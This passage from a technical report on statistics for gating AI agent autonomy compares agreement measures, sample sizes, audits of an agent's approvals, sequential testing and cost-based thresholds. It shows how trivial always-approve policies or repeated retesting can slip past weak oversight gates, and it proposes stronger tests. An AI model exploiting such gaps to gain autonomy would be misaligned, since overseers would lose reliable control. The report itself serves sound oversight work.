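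Alipour and colleagues suggest that better models may not solve the problem. Their evidence is limited because they tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, and they showed those models only the comment and the community's description and rules. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole conversation under review, which a model could not have seen from the comment alone.

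### Skill against a simple rule

Grouping shows where an agent does well. A complementary check is to ask how much it adds to something much simpler. Always-approve is the simplest comparison, but most organizations could also run an allowlist, which approves anything on a fixed list and stops the rest, or a keyword filter. If p_rule is the rule's raw agreement with the human, the agent's skill against it is

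(p_o − p_rule) / (1 − p_rule)

Skill has the general form of a chance correction, with a working rule in place of chance. It equals one minus the ratio of the agent's disagreements with the human to the rule's. A skill of 0 means the agent matches the human only as often as the rule does.

In the worked example, suppose an allowlist covers the 9,000 obvious approvals. It stops everything else, so it matches the human on all 500 obvious stops and about half of the hard cases. That makes 9,750 agreements, the same as the agent. Three measures of the same agent then give very different results:

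- its skill against always-approve is (0.975 − 0.925)/0.075, or 0.67;
- its kappa is 0.82;
- its skill against the allowlist is 0.

Now suppose the human's decisions on the hard cases do follow a pattern, and a better agent matches 400 of them, 200 stops and 200 approvals. Raw agreement is then 99%, and kappa rises only from 0.82 to 0.93. Skill against the allowlist rises from 0 to (0.99 − 0.975)/0.025 = 0.6, which is also the better agent's kappa on the hard cases.

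When p_rule is fixed, this measure ranks agents in the same order as raw agreement and counts both kinds of error equally. Replacing both disagreement counts with totals weighted by the seriousness of each error removes that limit. If a missed stop counts ten times as much as a needless one, the original agent's 125 missed stops and 125 needless ones give a total of 125 × 10 + 125 = 1,375. The allowlist makes 250 needless stops and misses none, so its total is 250.

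The comparison should use the best rule the organization could run without the agent, because a weak rule makes any agent look good. Nobody should adjust that rule after seeing the results. Counting how often the agent and the rule choose differently also helps, since any gain has to come from those cases. In *AskALCF*, the model and the rules differed on 354 of 2,169 turns.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares several automatic evaluators with two people who judged whether customer-service agents had handled requests correctly in 120 simulated airline and retail conversations. The simplest evaluator checked only whether the agent had changed the database when the task required a change and left it alone otherwise. It agreed with the people on 76.6% of cases, after weighting to represent all 2,160 conversations in the experiment. An evaluator that always answered "correct"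 would have agreed on 56.8%.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Skill against always "correct" | Skill against the database check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 58.4% | 0.04 | −0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 73.7% | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Comparison with the correct final database | 81.8% | 0.58 | 0.22 |

Sol is clearly better than a constant answer, but the gap between Sol and a check that uses no language model is within sampling error. The check also had an advantage, because it used the benchmark's record of whether each task called for a change, which a live service would have to work out for itself. The main evaluators Im tested agreed with people 59.5% to 67.2% of the time on whether the agents had followed company policy, while always answering "compliant" scored 68.8%.

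### Aickin's alpha

When nobody has measured difficulty, a statistical model can try to estimate how many cases were hard. Gwet built AC1 on the premise that raters guess on only some cases. Mikel Aickin had published a coefficient with a similar premise in 1990, also called alpha but unrelated to Krippendorff's. AgreeStat explains that Aickin's alpha is the share of all cases that both judges classify identically for a reason and not by chance. The model has two kinds of case:

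- on easy cases, the judges always agree;
- on hard cases, they decide independently, each with their own stop rate.

Write u and v for the human's and the agent's stop rates on hard cases. Alpha has the same form as kappa, but chance agreement comes from the hard cases alone:

p_e = uv + (1 − u)(1 − v)

Nobody knows which cases are hard, so Aickin estimates u and v in steps. The first step uses the judges' overall stop rates, which gives ordinary kappa. Each later step uses the latest value to improve the estimates of u and v, then calculates a new alpha from them, until alpha stops changing. For the two clinicians who sorted 100 patients with back pain, this took ten rounds and gave 0.40, between the kappa of 0.32 and the AC1 of 0.53.

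With two actions, the equations also have a direct solution when no count is zero and the judges agree at least as often as chance would predict:

alpha = 1 − [b + c + √(bc) × (√(a/d) + √(d/a))] / n

The method therefore needs only the agreement table. *Aickin's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Belisle, 2013) provides a function for the statistical language R that takes the table as input.

For the worked example, alpha is 0.924, so the model estimates that 7.6% of cases are hard, when the true share is 5%. The error arises because the model also ties the proportion of stops among easy cases to the judges' stop rates on hard ones. In the example, the judges stop half of the hard cases but only one in 19 of the easy ones, which the model does not allow. The fitted stop rate for hard cases is 21%. This error can't be detected from the table, because the model's three unknowns (alpha, u and v)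 can fit the table's three independent counts exactly.

A second person's decisions would help, because three judges produce seven independent counts. That is enough to estimate the stop rate on easy cases separately and still check whether the model fits. If the second person also tossed a coin on the hard cases, this larger model would recover the true 5%.

According to AgreeStat, the most restrictive assumption in Aickin's model is that both judges find the same cases hard. This is doubtful even for two people, and more so for a person and an agent with different information. But AgreeStat gives a different reason for not favouring alpha, which is that it can hardly reach 1 when some cases are hard. If alpha estimates the share of easy cases, it should be below 1 whenever some are hard.

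Using alpha to score an agent, though, is a serious mistake. The formula fails for always-approve because two of its counts are zero. To handle empty cells, Aickin adds one case to the table, divided equally among the cells. Always-approve then gets an alpha of 0.84, close to the cautious agent's 0.88, because the model treats most of the shared approvals as easy cases that both judges understood. Alpha is also based on the assumption that agreement on hard cases is luck, so an agent gets no credit for getting them right. In the worked example, the second agent matched the human on every hard case, but its alpha is 0.924, the same as for the agent that tossed a coin.

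## How many decisions are needed

Splitting a trial into easy and hard cases leaves fewer decisions in each group, and human stops are rare even before the split. In a trial of 1,000 decisions from the running example, the human would stop about 20, and chance alone could make that number 12 or 29.

Only those 20 of the 1,000 cases count towards sensitivity, the share of the human's stops that the agent also makes. If the human stopped 20% of cases, a trial of 100 decisions would also contain 20 stops and would measure sensitivity just as precisely.

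### Intervals for sensitivity

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a share p observed in m cases, Wilson's interval is

[p + z²/2m ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m)

with z = 1.96. If the cautious agent catches 15 of 20 human stops, its sensitivity is 0.75 and the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89. The agent might miss almost half of the stops or only one in nine. The lenient agent would catch about 8 of the 20, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.61, which overlaps the cautious agent's. With 200 stops, the intervals are 0.69 to 0.80 and 0.33 to 0.47, and the difference is clear.

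Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for small tests of language models. The textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/m), is often too narrow. In their simulations with 100 cases, it contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. It also has zero width when an agent catches every stop, whereas Wilson's runs from 0.84 to 1 for 20 catches out of 20.

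### Standard errors for kappa and AC1

A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies between samples, and an approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The simplest formula for kappa is

√(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e)

which treats chance agreement, p_e, as a known constant. For the cautious agent and 1,000 decisions, it gives 0.0054/0.0584, or 0.092.

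In reality p_e also varies from sample to sample. Gwet reproduces a formula from 1969 that allows for this. If h is the human's stop rate and g the agent's, the squared standard error is

{(a/n)[1 − (g + h)(1 − κ)]² + (d/n)[1 − (2 − g − h)(1 − κ)]² + (1 − κ)²[(c/n)(1 − g + h)² + (b/n)(1 + g − h)²] − [κ − p_e(1 − κ)]²} / [n(1 − p_e)²]

This gives 0.080. It is smaller than 0.092 because a sample with more disagreements usually also has more stops, which lowers p_e and partly offsets the drop in kappa.

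For AC1 with two actions, Honda and Ohyama give a shorter formula. Writing A for 1 − p_e and e for 1 − AC1, the squared standard error is

[Ae − (A² − 4A + 2)e² − A(2A − 1)e³] / (nA²)

The cautious agent's standard error for AC1 is 0.006.

| | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human stops | 20 | 200 |
| Sensitivity (0.75) | 0.53 to 0.89 | 0.69 to 0.80 |
| Kappa (0.486), simple formula | 0.31 to 0.67 | 0.43 to 0.54 |
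| Kappa (0.486), full formula | 0.33 to 0.64 | 0.44 to 0.54 |
| AC1 (0.968) | 0.957 to 0.980 | 0.964 to 0.972 |

These formulas assume a large random sample of unrelated cases. They also treat the human and the agent as fixed, so the intervals don't show how much kappa would change with a different reviewer. To count as large, a sample must include enough rare cases. In Gwet's simulations, where 5% of cases were of the rare kind, the full formula for kappa was nearly right with 100 cases. With 20 cases, about one of them rare, the true variance was almost five times what the formula gave. The AC1 formula worked even with 20 cases, but Honda and Ohyama caution that an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate may cover the true AC1 less often than it should.

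Gwet compares each coefficient with its standard error and concludes that AC1 appears to be the most accurate. But AC1 varies little between samples partly because it varies little between agents. On 1,000 decisions, the cautious agent's interval for AC1 contains the values for both trivial policies, random-stop (0.959) and always-approve (0.980). Its interval for kappa is over ten times as wide but lies far above 0, the value for both policies.

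Software can also report the wrong standard error. Some formulas assume that the judges agree only by chance, which is appropriate for testing whether kappa is 0 but not for calculating an interval. *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (Gwet, 2020) tested a standard error formula that widely used programs apply to Fleiss' kappa, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 56 to 60% of the time. With 1,000 decisions, the corresponding formula for Cohen's kappa would give the cautious agent an interval of 0.43 to 0.54, but an interval that narrow requires about 10,000 decisions.

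### When decisions come in sessions

Decisions from one coding session or one customer often resemble each other, so a second decision from the same session adds less information than one from a new session. The design effect measures the loss. If each session contains m decisions and ρ is the correlation between results in the same session, the variance of an average such as raw agreement grows by a factor of

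1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 1,000 decisions come from 50 sessions of 20 and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9 and the trial is only as informative as about 345 unrelated decisions.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a language model's score on 100 mathematics problems varied when problems shared templates. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 were variants of ten templates. In the ten-template case, intervals that treated the problems as unrelated contained the true score only 51% of the time.

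The session bootstrap allows for related decisions without a formula for the standard error. Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, uses this method, with patients in place of sessions:

1. Draw sessions at random from the trial, putting each one back before the next draw, until there are as many as in the original trial.
2. Keep every decision in the drawn sessions, counting a session twice if it came up twice, and calculate kappa.
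3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the kappas is the interval.

*Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* (2026) did this with 5,000 resamples. Each patient's X-ray had nine possible findings, so the researchers drew whole patients and kept all nine together. Drawing whole customers may likewise be safer if one customer has many sessions.

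The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few sessions. In Qiu's tests, its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but 85% with ten. On a set of programming tasks from only two software projects, they contained it 53% of the time. Sensitivity depends only on sessions in which the human stopped something. If all 20 human stops came from three sessions, the bootstrap interval for sensitivity is based on only those three, even if the trial had 50.

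If there are too few sessions, Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to 93–98%. Spreading the trial over more sessions from the start is better still.

### Can anyone plan a trial around kappa?

Researchers usually choose a sample size large enough to bring the standard error below some target. AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* summarizes an argument by Gwet that no sample size can guarantee this for kappa. However many cases two judges decide, some possible table of their decisions gives a standard error above 0.31.

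The worst table has one shared stop, one disagreement and any number of shared approvals. When approvals are very numerous, kappa is close to F1, which is 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67. If the counts of shared stops and disagreements each vary as rare events do, the variance of F1 is

4a(b + c)(a + b + c) / (2a + b + c)⁴

which is 8/81 for this table. The square root is 0.314, and adding a million more shared approvals would not reduce it.

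This rules out a guarantee that covers every stop rate, but planning is still possible. The worst table occurs only if stops become rarer as the trial grows. If the stop rate stays at 2%, increasing the trial from 1,000 to 10,000 decisions reduces the cautious agent's standard error from 0.080 to 0.025. Planners therefore need a rough stop rate from past records, and should continue the trial until it has enough human stops rather than end it after a fixed number of decisions.

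### The rule of three

If an agent misses none of the human's stops, its true miss rate may still be above zero. An agent with miss rate θ catches m stops in a row with probability (1 − θ)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for θ gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed to have had no deaths or complications, and credited it to Hanley.

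To show a miss rate below about 1%, an agent has to catch 300 human stops without a miss. That takes 15,000 decisions if the stop rate is 2%, and 300,000 if it is 0.1%. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 300.

A lower target needs far fewer stops. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), which concerns searches for relevant documents in large collections, finds that 14 relevant documents are enough to show with 95% confidence that a search finds at least 80% of all relevant documents, provided it finds all 14. A larger trial mainly makes good agents less likely to fail by bad luck. An agent that catches 90% of stops would catch 14 in a row only 23% of the time. With 100 stops, it could miss 13 and still meet the 80% standard, so it would pass about 88% of the time.

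### Auditing the agent's approvals

Having people decide 15,000 cases is expensive, so an organization may prefer to review only some of the agent's decisions. Reviewing only the agent's stops cannot show how many stops it missed, although their small number makes them easy to review. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that selects items for review. A review limited to the agent's stops would give the same results whether a person would have stopped all of the cases the agent approved or none of them.

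An audit therefore needs two parts. For the cautious agent, reviewers check all 400 stops and a random 300 of the 9,600 approvals. They should see the 700 cases in mixed order, without the agent's answers. They find that 150 of the 400 stops were right. If they find no missed stops among the 300 approvals, the rule of three puts the miss rate among approvals below about 1%, which still allows 96 missed stops in 9,600. Sensitivity is then at least

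150 / (150 + 96) = 0.61

The exact calculation for drawing 300 cases from a finite pool of 9,600 allows 93 missed stops and gives 0.62.

The cautious agent actually missed 50 stops, so a random sample of 300 approvals would contain one or two of them on average. It would contain none only about a fifth of the time. One miss in the sample would be consistent with as many as about 150 in the whole pool, which would reduce the lower bound on sensitivity to 0.50. Two misses would reduce it to about 0.43.

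No other way of choosing which approvals to check could guarantee the same result with far fewer checks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that to rule out m missed stops among N approvals with 95% confidence, any audit that always succeeds when no stops were missed must check at least 0.95N/m approvals on average. A simple random check needs at most about 3N/m, roughly three times that minimum.

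Their guarantees assume that reviewers make no mistakes. A reviewer who errs on 3% of cases would wrongly mark about nine of the 300 approvals as missed stops. Each of those nine represents 32 approvals, so the audit's estimate of missed stops would be nearly 300 too high. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss and a sample of the other approvals.

Organizations should publish the bound as well as the best estimate. Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a small sample may contain no misses and give a false impression of perfection. If people who evaluate their own system report only the estimate, they have a reason to check fewer cases, because each extra check might turn up a miss.

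### Looking harder where stops are likely

Reviewers can often tell which approvals are riskier, for example from the amount of a payment or another model's risk score. Checking more of the risky ones gives a better estimate for the same effort, provided that the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. As Webber explains, if reviewers check n_s of the N_s cases in a group and find r_s that should have been stopped, the estimate for the whole group is

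N_s × r_s / n_s

and the estimates for all the groups add up to the total.

Suppose a risk score flags 600 of the cautious agent's 9,600 approvals, including 40 of the 50 missed stops. Reviewers check 100 of the flagged approvals and 200 of the other 9,000, so each miss they find counts as 6 if it was flagged and 45 if it was not. If they find seven misses, all flagged, they estimate 42 missed stops in total.

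| How reviewers choose 300 approvals | Standard deviation of the estimated number of missed stops |
|---|---|
| At random | 39 |
| 200 flagged, 100 others | 31 |
| 100 flagged, 200 others | 25 |

Checking 100 flagged approvals and 200 others is about as precise as checking 700 at random. Shifting more of the checks to the flagged group makes the estimate worse, because each miss found among the others then counts as 90 misses.

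*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a classifier that looks for paragraphs about wages, which are rare in notes of a central bank's talks with firms. It sampled 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups and weighted the results. Compared with random sampling, this reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimates from 0.034 to 0.014, but reduced the spread of the precision estimates only from 0.045 to 0.036. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) similarly reports that targeted sampling helps less with accuracy than with F1, because accuracy depends less on the rare class.

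Kappa needs the same weighting, because a sample with extra stops gives a higher kappa than the live stream. Suppose an organization runs the cautious agent on 200 past human stops and 200 past approvals, and the agent catches 150 of the stops and needlessly stops 5 of the approvals. Unweighted kappa is about 0.72, the same as on a balanced stream. Each sampled approval represents 49 on the live stream, so weighting turns the 5 needless stops into 245 and returns kappa to its live-stream value of 0.49.

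The weighted kappa is also less certain than it looks. It would be 0.59 if the sample had happened to contain 3 needless stops, and 0.39 if it had contained 8. Adding stops to the sample makes the sensitivity estimate more precise, but estimating kappa on the live stream also requires a large sample of ordinary approvals.

### Testing until the agent passes

All these intervals assume the organization tests once. Suppose a gate requires a sensitivity of at least 0.80, and an agent passes if it catches 14 human stops in a row. The cautious agent, whose sensitivity is 0.75, would pass a single test only 1.8% of the time. If the organization can test it ten times with new cases, the chance of at least one pass is about 16%. If the organization watches the live results until the agent has caught 14 in a row, the agent will eventually pass, on average after about 220 human stops.

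If engineers study the missed stops, fix them and test the agent again on the same cases, the agent may pass because it has learned those cases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that even knowing whether an earlier version passed gives away information about the test. They require either new cases for each round or a method for repeated testing that the organization chooses in advance. New cases make each test fair, but the chance that some inadequate version passes still grows with the number of versions tested.

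One such method is error spending, which divides the 5% risk of a false pass among the planned tests. The first test might get 2.5% and the second 1.25%, halving each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. For a sensitivity of 0.80, the agent would then have to catch all 17 stops in the first test, all 20 in the second and all 23 in the third.

An anytime-valid test lets people check the results after every case and stop whenever they like. One version works like a bet against the claim that the agent's sensitivity is 0.80 or lower. The score starts at 1. Each time the human stops a case, the score is multiplied by 0.95/0.80 = 1.1875 if the agent also stopped it, and by 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 if the agent missed it. The agent passes if the score ever reaches 20.

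For an agent with a sensitivity of exactly 0.80, the average multiplier is

0.80 × 1.1875 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 1

so the bet is fair, and for a worse agent it loses money on average. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The risk of a false pass therefore stays at or below 5% no matter how often anyone looks, provided that the agent does not change and the cases are unrelated. The price is a slightly longer trial. A perfect run has to last 18 stops instead of 14, and an agent that catches 95% of stops would need a little over 30 on average, or about 1,600 decisions at a stop rate of 2%.

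## Setting the rule for autonomy and keeping it under review

A trial can estimate how many of the human's stops an agent catches, but someone still has to decide how many are enough. Recent proposals for governing agents describe who may grant or withdraw autonomy, though few specify the score an agent must reach.

### How current proposals grant autonomy

Most proposals let an agent earn autonomy in steps, separately for each kind of work. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), the same sales agent can assess new customers alone but negotiate contracts only in shadow mode. Only a person can raise the agent's autonomy level for a skill, an ordinary program can lower it after a serious failure, and no language model can edit the record. The paper leaves open how results should otherwise change the level.

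How much autonomy an agent should have depends on risk as well as ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers judge the highest level of autonomy the agent could handle, then lower it until the risk is acceptable. The acceptable level depends largely on whether people can undo a mistake. They can usually reverse a change to computer code, but not a command to a chemical plant.

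Weber and Taneja give the most explicit rule. For each skill, their agent first observes, then drafts in isolation, then drafts for a person's approval, and finally acts alone. At each promotion after the first, the rule looks at a window of consecutive outputs and sets four conditions:

1. People corrected a smaller share of outputs than they did three windows earlier.
2. That share is at or below a fixed ceiling.
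3. If a validated quality score exists, enough of the outputs reach a minimum score.
4. A person authorizes the promotion.

Weber and Taneja give no number for the ceiling. With a ceiling of 5%, all four agents in the running example would meet the second condition. If the reviewer corrected every disagreement, the correction rate would be 1.6% for the lenient agent, 2.0% for always-approve, 3.0% for the cautious agent and 3.9% for random-stop. Lowering the ceiling to 2.5% would exclude the cautious agent but keep always-approve. The quality score may not exclude always-approve either, because it is also a share of all outputs, and 98% of always-approve's outputs are right.

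The first condition is meant to exclude an agent that never improves, but such an agent can meet it by chance. With windows of 100 outputs, an agent that always approves would have a lower correction rate than it had three windows earlier about 40% of the time. It would have a 78% chance of meeting the first two conditions in at least one of its first three checks. A flawless agent could never meet the first condition, because its correction rate would always be 0 and could never fall.

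Weber and Taneja's warning about reviewers who stop checking doesn't cover this problem, because always-approve would pass even if the reviewer caught every error.

Other proposals require more evidence. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes an agent for running computer networks, requires the agent to keep meeting a threshold on every measure, including how often the system has to roll back its changes. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, ties each level of autonomy to results on a fixed set of test cases. Adding measures or test cases rules out an agent that always approves only if at least one of them detects cases the agent should have stopped.

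### Putting a cost on each error

If a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a missed stop has a loss of R, an agent with c needless stops and b missed stops has a total loss of c + bR.

| Policy | Cost | R = 1 | R = 20 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-approve | 200R | 200 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Random-stop | 196 + 196R | 392 | 4,116 | 19,796 |
| Lenient | 40 + 120R | 160 | 2,440 | 12,040 |
| Cautious | 250 + 50R | 300 | 1,250 | 5,250 |
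| Stop everything | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

Among the four agents, always-approve does the least harm when R is below 0.5, the lenient agent when R is between 0.5 and 3, and the cautious agent when R is above 3. An agent does less harm than always-approve when aR is greater than c. When R = 1, this is the same as the earlier rule for raw agreement, which the cautious agent fails. The cautious agent passes once a missed stop does more than 1.67 times as much harm as a needless one.

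If a stop means passing the case to a reviewer who decides it correctly, the last row also shows the result of having a person review every case. The cautious agent does better than full review until R reaches 191, and the lenient agent does better until R reaches about 81. An organization therefore doesn't need a precise R. The cautious agent is the best choice for anyone who thinks a missed stop is between 3 and 191 times as bad as a needless one.

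*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) divides such costs by the cost of the best policy that always gives the same answer. A result above 1 means the organization would do better to ignore the agent and use that policy. At R = 20, the best constant policy is to approve everything, and the results are 0.31 for the cautious agent, 0.61 for the lenient one and 1.03 for random-stop. At R = 100, the best constant policy is to stop everything, and the lenient agent scores 1.23.

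Ferrer also shows that familiar measures imply a value of R. Raw agreement sets it to 1, and balanced accuracy, like J, sets it to 49 on this stream. The F1 score weights both errors equally, but if two agents make the same number of errors, the one that stops more cases scores higher. The cautious agent, with 300 errors, therefore gets the same F1 as the lenient agent, with 160. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends replacing F-scores and the Matthews correlation with an expected cost.

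Costs also determine the earlier choice between the cautious agent, which had the higher MCC, and the sweeping agent, which had the higher J. The sweeping agent makes 2,000 needless stops, so it costs less only when R is above 35.

A fixed R assumes that errors do not spread, although an agent that builds on its own unreviewed work can repeat and enlarge a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to the cost of an action:

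T(a) = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, r is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread. If β is 0, the cheapest policy is to review everything if h is larger than r and nothing if h is smaller. If errors spread and h is smaller than r, the best share to leave unreviewed is (r − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 1. In the book's examples, that share is 78% when h is about a third of r, and 8% when h is 80% of r. The formula treats all actions alike, so an organization can do better by reviewing the riskiest ones.

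### Which measure suits a gate

A measure for an autonomy gate should give trivial policies a failing score and show missed stops. Ideally, it would also allow comparisons between streams, work with few human stops and handle more than two actions. No measure does all five. In the table, the needless-stop rate is c/(c + d), the share of the cases the human approved that the agent stopped.

| Measure | Fails trivial policies | Shows missed stops | Compares streams | Steady with few stops | Several actions |
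|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kappa | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| AC1 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| PABAK | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Positive agreement | If stops are rare | Partly | No | No | One at a time |
| Sensitivity with needless-stop rate | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | One at a time |
| Expected cost | Yes | Through R | After adjustment | No | Yes |

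The three measures that stay steady when stops are rare do so because they barely respond to stops. They are also the three that an agent can pass by approving everything.

Sensitivity and the needless-stop rate are the best measures for a gate. A policy that ignores the case has an expected sensitivity equal to its expected needless-stop rate, so an agent shows skill when its sensitivity is clearly higher than its needless-stop rate. A manager can set a minimum for sensitivity and a maximum for the needless-stop rate without knowing any statistics. Both limits are necessary because an agent that stops every case has a sensitivity of 1. The manager can then use expected cost to rank the agents that meet both limits.

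Expected cost can also still be used when the stop rate changes, because Ferrer's formula can combine the error rates from a trial with the stop rate expected in use. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, recommends expected cost when users want to set the class frequencies themselves, and balanced accuracy when every class should count equally.

A small trial can show that an agent is worth having. In a trial of 1,000 decisions, the cautious agent would make about 15 correct stops and 25 needless ones. At R = 20, it would save 15 × 20 − 25 = 275 compared with always-approve, with an approximate 95% interval of 120 to 430. But the trial could not show that the agent meets a strict limit, because its sensitivity could still be between 0.53 and 0.89.

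Using costs has drawbacks. R is partly a guess, so the organization should set it before the trial. A single R also gives every missed stop the same weight, even though one may cost ten dollars and another ten thousand. Setting separate costs for small and large cases reduces this problem.

Errors in the human decisions are harder to deal with. If we compared a flawless agent with the reviewer who errs on 3% of cases, the agent would seem to miss 294 stops and make 6 needless ones. At R = 20, these apparent errors would cost 5,886, which is 0.62 of the best constant policy's cost and twice the cautious agent's 0.31. Costs and sensitivity are only meaningful after someone has checked a sample of the disagreements.

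Checking labels for a study differs from setting a rule for autonomy because no action follows from the labels, so there is no need to weigh the harm of a missed stop. Kappa or Krippendorff's alpha suits this purpose, together with raw agreement and the agreement on each label. AC1 remains an option for raters of known competence.

### Letting the agent decide only some cases

None of this requires handing over the whole stream. An agent can act alone on cases where it is confident and pass the rest to a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose the cut-off so that the agent's agreement with people stays above a target. They used language models to judge which of two answers people would prefer. Their method has four steps:

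1. Collect cases that people have decided, and record the model's answer and confidence for each.
2. Start with a very high cut-off and count the disagreements among the cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate that holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%.
4. Lower the cut-off as long as the bound stays within the target.

On a set of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the method let models judge 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Using GPT-4's unadjusted confidence with a cut-off of 0.9 let the model judge 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of splits.

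Much depends on how the model's confidence is measured. Jung and colleagues found GPT-4 overconfident both when they asked it to state its confidence as a number and when they used the probability it assigned to its answer. They got better results by asking the model several times, each time with sample judgements from a different person, and averaging the answers. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee also assumes that disagreement falls as confidence rises. They train a separate estimator because this assumption can fail.

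Later systems give the agent more than two options. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second method of evaluation, which leaves fewer cases undecided. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) sorts actions into those the agent carries out, refuses, or asks a person about, with one threshold to adjust the balance. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent also asks whenever an action is irreversible or exceeds a spending limit, regardless of its confidence.

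The cost ratio gives a natural cut-off. If a person would stop a case with probability p, approving it has an expected cost of pR and passing it to a person has an expected cost of 1 − p. Approving is cheaper when

p < 1 / (1 + R)

which is 4.8% for R = 20. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) adjusts a classifier's cut-off in a similar way, for both the cost of errors and the base rate.

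In the earlier audit example, a risk score flagged 600 of the cautious agent's 9,600 approvals, including 40 of its 50 missed stops. A flagged approval has a 6.7% chance of being a missed stop, which is above the cut-off, and an unflagged one has a 0.1% chance. If people decide the flagged cases, missed stops fall from 50 to 10 and needless stops rise from 250 to 810. At R = 20, the weighted error total falls from 1,250 to 1,010. People then decide 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and the agent approves the other 9,000 alone.

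Two agents with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Accuracy doesn't show how well an agent's confidence separates its good decisions from its bad ones.

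### Guarantees that always-approve can meet

Jung and colleagues' method guarantees agreement across all the cases that the model judges. This guarantee is informative when people compare two answers, because the order of the answers is arbitrary and neither choice should dominate. It is much less informative on a stream with 2% stops. In 500 test cases, an always-approve model that reported full confidence every time would disagree with the human about 10 times, and the upper bound on its disagreement rate would be about 3.1%. The method would therefore let it decide every case alone with a guarantee of 95% agreement. *SCOPE* (2026) has the same weakness, since it also limits the error rate among all accepted judgements.

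A separate guarantee for each of the agent's actions is a partial improvement. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a model to judge whether other agents completed their tasks. The judge has one threshold for rejecting an attempt without human review and another for accepting one, each with its own error limit. But if most attempts fail, the judge can meet the error limit for rejections by rejecting everything. On one set of web tasks, only 16% of attempts succeeded, so rejecting them all would be wrong 16% of the time, within an error limit of 20%. A standard method allowed the judge to decide 98% of those attempts alone.

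Gan and colleagues attribute that result to the tendency of attempts at the same task to succeed or fail together. When they redrew whole tasks at random, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of samples instead of the promised 5%. Their remedy, which resembles the session bootstrap, makes the guarantee more reliable. But they found that the share of attempts a judge could reject alone still depended closely on the base rate of failure and how well the judge ranked the attempts. Few judges could accept attempts alone under a practical limit.

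Approvals are the common action in the invented stream, so the easy and hard sides are reversed. A policy of always approving is wrong in only 2% of its approvals, so it would meet a 5% limit on wrong approvals.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, group errors by the correct answer instead. They limit the error rate separately for each true class, counting only the cases that the classifier decides. An agent that always approves would exceed the limit for cases that a person would stop, because it gets all of them wrong. Their method chooses two cut-offs, leaves the cases between them undecided, and keeps both error rates within their limits with high probability. The guarantee still holds if the stop rate changes, provided that the mix of cases within each class stays the same.

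Such a guarantee requires many more human stops. The 500 test cases contain about 10, and catching all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 26%. The test cases must also be separate from those used to train the agent.

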